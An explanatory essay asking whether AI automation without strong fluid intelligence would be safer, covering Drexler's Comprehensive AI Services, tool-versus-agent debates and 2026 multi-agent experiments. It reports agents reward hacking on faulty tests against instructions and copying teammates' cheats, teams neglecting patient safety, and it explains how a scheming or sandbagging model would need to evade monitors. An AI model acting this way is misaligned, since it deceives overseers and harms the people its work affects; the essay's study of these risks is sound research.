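# Whether automation without fluid intelligence would make the AI transition safer

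## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the skill and knowledge built from past experience. People who study the risks of AI now use these terms to describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because these models learn from enormous quantities of text, it is hard to tell how much of their ability is recall and how much is reasoning.

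If most paid work needs only crystallized skill, AI could transform the economy before anyone builds an adaptable general agent, a system that pursues goals over many steps, chooses its own actions and copes with new situations across many domains. Many of the gravest fears about AI concern such agents, so a period of automation without them might be safer. The order of events matters even to someone who expects these agents eventually. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, observes that serious discussion often centres on runaway self-improvement and scheming systems, but that the world may already look very different by the time either arrives.

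Some people in the AI industry defend the economic half of the claim. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that existing algorithms would suffice to automate white-collar work given enough of the right data, even if algorithmic progress stopped, though he did not expect it to stop. His colleague Trenton Bricken estimated that this would take five years, and thought it would hold even if engineers had to spoon-feed the model every task. Douglas argued that collecting the data is cheap compared with the salaries paid for such work. He imagined training a model on recordings of people's screens, then improving it by trial and error on results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. This procedure does not require the model to learn an unfamiliar job unaided.

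The amount of data this would take is disputed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) grants that today's algorithms would need a huge amount to automate the full economy. Companies already pay for some of this data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. But Forethought expects AI systems doing AI research to invent a method of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. If inventing such a method turns out cheaper than recording every occupation, the conditional claim would fail, because the economy would get fluid intelligence along with its automation.

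Nobody knows what share of paid work is crystallized in the relevant sense. A bookkeeper might apply settled rules for most of the week, spend an afternoon on a client whose affairs fit none of them, and learn over a year what the employer cares about. Douglas urged governments to divide their economies into measurable tasks and track how well AI does each one. He also said that tax work had no test comparable to those for programming.

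### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell, a British-American psychologist, published the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability in a 1943 paper on testing adults. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints the definitions. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgment in a particular field that fluid ability originally built but that no longer require insight to work.

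Cattell's former student John Horn, who developed the theory with him, used a puzzle to show the difference between fluid and crystallized intelligence. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients and gets *x* + ½(100 − *x*) × 2 = 100. A child who has never met algebra has to find a method, and can do so by noticing that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the patients average one shoe each, which also gives 100.

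Part of the idea came from studies of brain surgery patients. Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, tested patients before and after operations for epilepsy. One man who had lost both frontal lobes scored 94 on a standard intelligence test after his operation, up from 83 before it. Hebb and the surgeon, Wilder Penfield, suspected that the damage would show in planning or in adapting to drastic change, which the tests did not measure. Hebb went on to separate two factors in intelligence, and the letters that Brown examined indicate that Cattell adopted these factors and renamed them.

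So good marks on a familiar kind of test are weak evidence of adaptability. The 2026 post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* draws the same lesson from AI. Two years earlier, its author had thought that human-level performance on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, would mean human-level general intelligence. Models went on to do very well on the SAT but stayed mediocre at much else.

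In Cattell's account, people build crystallized skill by using their own fluid ability, whereas a language model gets much of its skill from people's recorded thinking. The analogy between them fails here in a way that matters for automation, because when the work changes, people have to do any new thinking that the model can't.

For AI systems, Cotton-Barratt offered a more exact version in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, a post of March 2025. It begins from a system's capacity for thought: the computing power available for working on a problem, together with the procedures that decide how to spend it. Crystallized intelligence is the performance a system reaches with only a little of that capacity, for instance in a single forward pass, one run of the input through the network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement that comes from using all of it. If *P* stands for performance,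 then

crystallized = *P*(little thinking)

fluid = *P*(full thinking) − *P*(little thinking)

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, illustrates both quantities. One of its networks proposes plausible moves without searching ahead, which is crystallized skill. A search procedure then explores how the game might continue after each move, and the extra strength this brings is fluid. AlphaGo also played against itself and trained its networks on the resulting games, so they learned to propose moves that it had previously needed search to find. Cotton-Barratt thinks a similar loop, in which AI systems work out new knowledge and then absorb it, could plausibly transform the world without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence.

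The formula is measurable, but it does not quite capture what Cattell meant. AlphaGo gains a great deal from thinking, yet it is useless outside Go. Long thinking can also amount to brute force. A commenter on the "mostly crystallized" post calculated that GPT-5.5, then the best performer on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, wrote between 40,000 and 60,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per puzzle, whereas people mostly solve them at a glance. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, wrote in a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) that passing the first and simplest version shows that a system has some fluid intelligence but gives little indication of how close it is to a human.

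*Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tests models on chess positions of varying novelty. It sorts the positions by how close they are to a model's training material and grades the model's play with a chess engine. A model that plays well only near its training material is relying on recall, however long it reasons. This test comes closer to the original sense of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new situations, which is the sense that matters for the conditional claim.

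In September 2026, Forethought still listed sample efficiency (how few examples a learner needs to pick up a skill) and generalisation to new situations among the areas where AI was weaker than humans. A model can therefore do well on a self-contained puzzle and still be slow to learn a new trade.

### Adaptability and agency

Arguments about "general AI" often conflate adaptability with agency, though a system can have either without much of the other. Adaptability is the capacity to cope with the unfamiliar by using fluid intelligence. A system has agency when it pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions.

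| | Little agency | Much agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited adaptability** | A spam filter, which sorts each message and stops | A robotaxi, which drives with nobody at the wheel but copes with only so much novelty |
| **High adaptability** | A proposed AI that only explains and predicts, and has no goals of its own | An adaptable general agent, such as an AI worker that could take up any job and learn it as it went |

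We can stay out of the table's bottom right-hand corner either by keeping AI systems narrow and letting them act, or by letting them understand anything and leaving the acting to people. The conditional claim concerns the top row, and someone who accepts it can be quite relaxed about autonomous machines as long as they remain bad at handling novelty. Someone who worries mainly about agency would instead separate the left column from the right, and would worry more about the robotaxi than about the all-purpose explainer.

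The boundaries are also easy to cross in practice. A predictor becomes part of an agent once somebody writes a program that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out.

### The optimistic case

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* presents the hopeful view. It claims that, at a given level of skill in the areas they have trained on, language models have much weaker fluid intelligence than people do. It does not claim that models merely parrot their training data, and it describes a sliding scale from shallow rules of thumb to a deep understanding that can invent new tools and concepts on the spot. If models' fluid intelligence remains relatively weak, progress will depend on where training data is available. It will be fastest in fields such as programming and mathematics, where computers can generate practice problems and check the answers, and will come later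 in fields such as business operations, once companies have set up the means of collecting data.

The author thinks that such systems, with their mixture of technical skill, broad knowledge and middling general intuition, could outcompete existing human organisations in valuable areas. But the author gives only about a 20% chance that the effect will seriously slow AI progress relative to forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid advances. The author therefore presents this as a scenario to watch for, not as the most likely future.

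The safety argument is about scheming, which means behaving well under observation to pursue some other goal later. To scheme successfully, a system would have to recognise that its goals differ from those of its overseers, work out how they monitor it, tell tests from real opportunities, and keep up the pretence for as long as the plan takes. Its training data contains little about the particular defences it faces, so it must reason through a new problem, and a single mistake may expose it. Its developers can test its abilities, look inside the network for signs of deception, monitor it with specialised AI systems, and tighten the security of the computers it runs on. A system with weak general reasoning would have to get past all of these defences at once.

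Sandbagging means deliberately hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. A model that reasons in writing about whether to sandbag leaves a record that a monitor can read. To avoid leaving a record, it would have to do the whole calculation inside a single forward pass. According to the post, a model probably couldn't hide the decision from every layer of oversight in any other way.

This argument is reasonable for long-range plots but weaker for dishonest habits. A model can learn lies and excuses from human writing, and it can discover during training that a certain kind of cheating earns a reward. Neither takes much fresh thinking, so crystallized deception is possible, though it should be easier to catch because it follows repeated patterns. The author also expects the safety benefit to last only while fluid intelligence remains weak. New kinds of AI are expected to end that period eventually,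 and perhaps to make the safety methods developed for the old kind ineffective.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rejects this whole picture. It treats general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks, and that a system needs in order to truly transform anything. The same property that lets a system be a genius engineer also lets it be a genius schemer, so on this view there is no safe period in which AI is transformative but not yet dangerous. Progress in chess is evidence against such a sharp division. The "mostly crystallized" post points out that language models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the amount of chess in their training data has probably not changed much. This looks like general skill rising by degrees, which is also a problem for the optimistic case, since that case needs general skill to stay low.

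### What "safer" could mean

AI might do great harm by four routes, and scheming belongs to only one of them, misaligned agents. These are systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and resist correction. Of the four dangers, this is the one that weak fluid intelligence most plausibly reduces.

However, a lack of fluid intelligence may increase the risk of accidents. In a new situation, a crystallized system tends to apply old habits, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly in unfamiliar ones. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests testing for brittleness with trap games, such as a chess variant in which controlling the centre of the board is a mistake. Outside a game, the damage depends on what people have connected the system to and how quickly somebody can step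 in.

People might also use AI to seize power. Rulers and companies have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers, who may refuse. Power concentration here means that AI replaces enough of these people that a small group no longer needs their consent. Much of their work is routine, and an obedient machine that handles new situations poorly could do it. A system with no goals of its own might even be more useful for seizing power.

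Gradual disempowerment does not require a malicious actor. Institutions stop needing human work and judgment, and people lose the influence that came with being needed. This risk grows as AI takes over more work, so more complete automation, as described in the conditional claim, would increase it. But a system that learns from records of human work cannot take over a new task until people have been doing it for a while, so people would keep having new tasks for as long as AI has this limitation. Those tasks might be unpleasant. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Douglas described a "pretty terrible decade" in which AI has taken the office jobs, robots and new medicines have not yet arrived, and people's main advantage is manual work. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought wages might rise instead, since human labour would complement something enormously valuable.

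The premise has weakened during 2026. According to a commenter on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, by the spring some models had reached humanlike scores of about 80% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though they used a lot of computing power. The cases therefore test both whether capable AI can stay mostly crystallized and whether that would make the world safer.

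## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the fullest statement of the hopeful view. Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was a colleague. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had explored the danger of a single machine that improves itself, escapes control and pursues its own goal. Drexler thought AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building such a machine.

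Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. An AI service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. Translation is a standard example. A superhuman translator might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would end when it returned the translated text, and seizing money or resisting shutdown would not improve the translation.

### How services could add up to general ability

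Drexler's argument starts from how people develop AI. Research and development consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything, so engineers can automate them piecemeal, and each new tool speeds up work on the next. If machines can take over any given human task, Drexler reasons, they can eventually take over all the tasks of AI research. Progress might then become extremely fast without any individual system rewriting itself, because the whole stock of tools would improve, much as engineers use machine tools to make better ones.

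The same reasoning applies to making products. To create a new service, somebody has to find out what the client wants, propose a design, train and test it, watch it in use and upgrade it. AI services can come to perform these tasks too. Once the pool of services includes one that develops new services, it can respond to a request that no existing service can meet by developing another. "Comprehensive" in Drexler's title therefore corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do whatever people can, except that it describes the whole pool and no single service needs to be general.

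Some of the products will be agents, such as self-driving cars, and Drexler does not object to them. He argues that agents can be products of the development process without running it.

He also disputes the common assumption that a system becomes more dangerous the harder its developers push its performance. If they reward a service for both quality and economical use of computation, any computation it spends on other matters counts against it. He writes that well-optimised components of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is persuasive for translation, but much less so for a service with a broad task, such as planning a company's strategy, because money and influence help with that task.

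### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks most writing about superintelligence conflates two meanings of "intelligent". The word can refer to the ability to learn, as when people call a child intelligent, or to competence, as when they call an expert intelligent. The two are hard to separate in people, although an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it and releasing a copy that can be highly competent but learns nothing in use.

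| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a task and learning from it | Happen together | Can happen apart |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies at once |
| Learning from experience | Built in | Optional |
| Passing on what was learned | Teaching and study | Copying a file |

Self-driving cars illustrate all four rows. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and the maker spreads the cost of training over all *N*. Engineers can test each update before releasing it. If they correct every new error promptly, the chance that any particular car will meet a given error is no more than 1/*N*. Having a person advise on every common situation when it first comes up would be intolerable for a single car, but costs little per car in a large fleet. These benefits don't extend to situations that only one car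 will ever meet.

A frozen service is the closest precursor to the idea of automation without fluid intelligence, because it relies on skill produced by an earlier process. It appeals to safety engineers because it does not change after they test it. Drexler objects to the assumption that competence always involves learning, because people who believe this will also assume that a capable system must be changeable and therefore unpredictable.

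However, freezing a system does not remove its fluid intelligence. Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary that shares the report's title, objected that a system can still plan or learn in use after its training has finished, for instance by writing to an external memory. Today's language models have fixed parameters after release, but a model that reasons at length about an unfamiliar problem is using fluid intelligence in Cotton-Barratt's sense. Freezing does guarantee that the system starts each job from the same point.

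Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he gives that ability to the development process. When conditions change and a service no longer works well, its developers, who may increasingly be AI services themselves, make a better one. The development process could therefore contain any amount of fluid intelligence, as long as the products don't. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* instead bases safety on fluid intelligence being scarce everywhere. Shah, discussing his summary with readers, suggested an interpretation of Drexler closer to scarcity, in which AI might never reach the human level at explicit reasoning and developers compensate with good simulators, data from many copies, and trials of many designs.

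A frozen service can adapt to a new situation only when its next version is released, so it responds to surprises more slowly than a person, who can improvise on the spot.

### Would anyone need general agents?

Drexler's case against general agents is largely about demand. Customers want a car that drives itself, a spacecraft design or a proof of a theorem, and no one such service needs every ability an AI could have. A general agent would need all the same abilities, plus the machinery for acquiring new ones, and would combine them in a way that made them hard to inspect. With separate services, engineers can test each component, commission rival designs and have one system look for flaws in another's proposals. Drexler thought military and commercial competition would add little reason to build a general agent. He still expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it,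 because so many people dream of doing so. He hoped that by then the world would have superhuman security services to contain it.

Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow AI research, in response to the common worry that people will drop oversight for the sake of speed. He distinguishes participating in research from guiding and monitoring it. Participants carry out steps of the research, and the rest of the work may have to wait for them. People who guide research set objectives and judge results, while those who monitor it watch what passes between systems, what resources the systems use and what they have become able to do. People can guide and monitor from outside the research loop without slowing it down. Drexler limits this argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, which he takes to have no direct effect on the outside world. Applications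 need more human involvement, though much of this is finding out what the customer wants. Anthropic's automation of its own research is now a practical test of the argument. The argument is weakest on comprehension, because people monitoring a very fast loop from outside still have to understand its output.

Drexler concedes that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions in areas such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, where speed is rewarded and whoever keeps a human in control may lose. He thinks people can keep control of strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from them. Leaders can also plan fast responses in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan and revise but provides for immediate retaliation. Senior people would therefore have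 strong reason to keep their authority.

The advice must also be honest. Suppose a recommendation has a probability *p* of persuading the client and brings a benefit *V* if the client follows it. If developers train a system to produce results, it will tend to maximise *p* × *V*, so it can improve its score by flattering the client or hiding risks. If they train it on *V* alone, manipulation gains it nothing. This is a solution for a developer who wants honest advice, but Drexler admits that competition may favour the manipulative version, since advice optimised for appeal can win more customers.

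In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, challenged the claim about strategy. He imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the chief executive. The company's narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The scenario also reveals a gap in the argument about the leader and the list. Leaders may well want to keep their authority, but a leader who cannot tell a good option from a bad one has little more than formal authority over the decision.

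Drexler devotes a chapter to the risks that remain in a world of services. People could use advanced services to build the very agents he hopes to avoid, including agents that aim to make as much money as possible. Services could strengthen malicious people, threaten jobs, privacy and military security, and produce addictive entertainment that harms people who enjoy it. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone designing them to, and Drexler calls for more research into when this would happen. He expected ordinary harms such as failures, abuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people thought, perhaps in more acute forms. By his own account, the model mainly reduces the danger from misaligned agents. It does much less to prevent power concentration, and it could speed up job losses.

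### The critics

Ngo was sympathetic to the economic half of the claim and thought AI services would plausibly replace people at most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. A model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. If the same happened across the professions, society might change enormously before AI became dangerous as an adversary.

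Ngo objected that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example was writing the critique itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote, and he could not see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that picks up new tasks without retraining. If developers do keep the services separate, something has to decide which ones to combine for an unfamiliar job. This overseer would need broad knowledge, long-range plans and command of all the other services, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

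Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He took deep learning to show that a system trained end to end, from raw input to final result, usually beats one that people assemble from parts. Drexler had already considered the idea that a single agent would do better and found it implausible. He saw no reason to expect a great advantage from training one undifferentiated system on conversation, driving and AI research together when researchers struggled to transfer skills even between similar games.

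The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), came closest to addressing the question of fluid intelligence. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People manage with common sense, which they presumably have because they know a little about thousands of subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agreed that such tasks might need AI that has a broad model of the world and can learn on the fly, but maintained that it would still be a service and need not be an agent. Drexler may be right about agency, but he can then no longer claim that the services would lack adaptability. Alexander also could not see why there would be no pressure to build agents if they were more effective. Several readers referred him to an essay by the writer Gwern, who argued that tools tend to become agents.

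The most practically important argument was about timing. Drexler hopes to contain dangerous agents using superhuman services, so the services have to exist for some time before the agents do. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, asked why somebody would not assemble an agent out of services as soon as they were good enough, which would leave almost no time to prepare. Shah replied that existing methods all produced systems that optimise over a limited time, and that planning over very long periods might need a separate breakthrough. But he could not really say why he found this plausible, and he agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle the matter.

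### What developers built instead

The month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT. The industry went on to build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) criticises the report for neglecting them and says it left the impression that a separate model would be trained from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper thought that the trend was towards one huge unified system, and that even GPT-4 was more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected.

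Three years later, a single model could do an even wider range of work. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote medical software and a news recommender, helped draft consulting proposals, graded the proposals and checked transcripts for negligence. Training one system for everything proved worthwhile, which Drexler had found implausible.

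Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023 and admitted that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. He still thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well. A company that wants a translator or a medical assistant can take a general model and narrow it with further training and instructions, so generality makes specialisation easier. He also granted that large language models seriously weakened his argument from complexity, since one system plainly could contain a wide range of abilities. He thought general agents might be more directly within reach than he had believed, and it now seemed likely that people would develop them. He expected the main threat to be people misusing AI through malice, irresponsibility or the pursuit of power.

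The revised version describes the jobs AI systems do more than the systems themselves. A general model can do a bounded job and stop, as a professor can spend an afternoon sorting post, but both remain able to do other things. In the 2019 version, developers could keep a service safe partly by leaving abilities out of it. When the service is a broad model with narrow instructions, its safety depends much more on those instructions, the surrounding software and the model's tendency to stay within its role.

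Services that share a model also lose some of their independence. Drexler relied on separate systems to criticise one another's work, and considered diversity among them essential. If the system doing a task and the system checking it are copies of the same model, they may well miss the same errors.

### Do services keep one another in check?

In the autumn of 2026, three research groups published experiments on how AI agents behave together. The experiments did not test CAIS, and the agents in each team usually ran on the same model. But companies build AI teams in roughly this way today, so the results are relevant to whether many limited systems are safer than one.

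Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single programming agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the software had to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of cases, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

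The teams sacrificed patients more readily than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two weaker models. But capability did not consistently predict the gap. On a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popularity and accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

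Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. Across all the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempts at repair. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

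Their results on review are the hardest to reconcile with Drexler's view. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. None reliably closed the gap. The gap did close on the sepsis task when the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and one programmer was in charge of the entire system's safety, with permission to change any file. This combination also worked best on the recommender, but it closed the gap only partly for Opus 4.6.

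Teams of agents can go wrong through imitation as well as neglect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

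Vaid put an AI reviewer between the agents, but it helped less than one would hope. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, went on to cheat. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

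The models' parameters were fixed, so Vaid's work also tests Drexler's separation of learning from competence. The agents picked up the habit of cheating from a file they had read. Some agents saw an accepted cheat while working on one problem, then started a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty from the start. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated, barely more than in the comparison group. Drexler recommended restarting systems to control what they retain. Doing so here would have removed most of the effect, but also much of the team's usefulness, because agents need a shared record to build on one another's work.

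Other results are more encouraging. When the record did not label the cheat as accepted, one teammate's warning cut cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut them to 2. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude's result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

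*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests AI agents in 77 scenarios in which users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compares a coordinator, one agent acting for everybody, with a team in which each user has an agent. Teams did worse in all four of the paper's settings. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as coordinator and 30% as a team whose members could message one another. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

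In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message one another and 70% when they could. Paliskara and colleagues then told agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. These simple instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. In another setting, where agents placed group orders, runs often failed because one agent checked out before reading its messages. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

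In these experiments, the same model often behaved worse in a group than alone, but that does not show that a single agent is safe. The experiments also did little to test Drexler's preferred arrangement, in which diverse systems have separate roles and share little memory. Drexler worried about whether intelligent systems would collude, and argued that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. The failures in these experiments did not require collusion, because agents ignored problems outside their own assignments, copied what had worked for a neighbour, or acted before a message reached them.

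The remedies raise Ngo's dilemma again. A rule that blocks checkout is easy to implement and limited in scope, but somebody has to know in advance which mistake to block. The safety lead can deal with mistakes that nobody listed, but it must be able to see the whole system and have the authority to change any part of it. Ngo thought an overseer with these powers would be the hardest to keep within bounds.

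## How chatbots were turned into agents

Drexler expected customers to want services and have little use for general agents. Other writers had hoped for a simpler AI that would answer questions and leave all the acting to people. ChatGPT worked this way when OpenAI released it in November 2022. By late 2026, companies were giving its successors software jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, often with nobody approving individual steps. The change tests whether a more cautious design can survive commercial pressure.

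### The tool AI proposal

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on making superintelligent agents safe. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his complaint that the institute had neglected tool AI, which informs or advises and leaves the action to a person. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

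Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first work out which action *A* would most increase some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then explains *A* and its likely consequences to the user, while an agent carries *A* out. If programmers can separate the two steps, as he thought they could in nearly all existing software, they can leave out the execution. He put no limit on the tool's fluid intelligence.

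He had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would not bother with elaborate safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also allowed that if a tool needed more data, its makers could stop reviewing particular steps in collecting it once those steps had proved reliable. A company can turn a tool into an agent by removing enough reviews in this way.

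Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that explaining a plan can itself do harm. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only by a search through billions of positions. People also can't check for themselves that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. If designers then tell the machine to give answers that people understand and accept, it has to choose its words by their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts certain death, and the patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

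Yudkowsky also denied that software gives advice by default. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and factory robots move, all without waiting for someone to accept a suggestion. Programmers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little. This argument was the better guide to what happened next because it doesn't depend on assumptions about superintelligence.

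In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool's own advice might lead people to turn it into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool, which may be cleverer than anyone else involved. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It might happen only as a by-product, or the plan might lead people to keep consulting the tool and doing as it recommends.

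A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still be to build an agent. He admitted that he had only a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised. Companies later built agents without a machine recommending that they do so.

### Gwern's argument

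Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they will be more commercially valuable and more intelligent.

The commercial argument begins with the time a person takes to approve each step. Suppose approval takes up a share *h* of the time for a decision, and the machine comes to do the rest *k* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

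1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at best double the firm's speed, while a rival that removes the overseer has no such limit.

The overseer also becomes less useful as the machine improves. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program chose most moves and the person picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and today people mostly help by preparing openings. Overseers who rarely need to intervene also lose the skill to do it well.

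Customers also want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and would prefer to be driven there. Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation, and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may delay agents, perhaps indefinitely in some places, but expects the pressure to build them to remain.

Gwern claims that agency makes a system more intelligent, because it learns and predicts better if it can choose what to do at every stage. During a computation, it can choose which parts of the input to examine and how long to think. In training, it can choose which examples to study. It can also request new data, run experiments in the world, and help design its own successor.

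A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it, as a toy problem shows. Suppose the system has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 above which a machine part fails. If it learns from parts picked at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε test results to locate the cut-off to within ε, or about 100 for an accuracy of 0.01. If it can choose which part to test, it tests the middle one, rules out half the scale and repeats on the other half. This takes about log₂(1/ε) tests, or about 7 for the same accuracy.

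A system can also fill gaps in human data by collecting its own experience. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by imitating human games, then reached superhuman strength through self-play, which also took it to positions that no human game in its data contained. Records of experts' work include few examples of recovering from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A tool that learns only from such records may be "safe" in the sense that it has no agency, but still be dangerously brittle.

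Gwern argues that an agent can match any tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps, because it can always choose not to act. This requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting helps.

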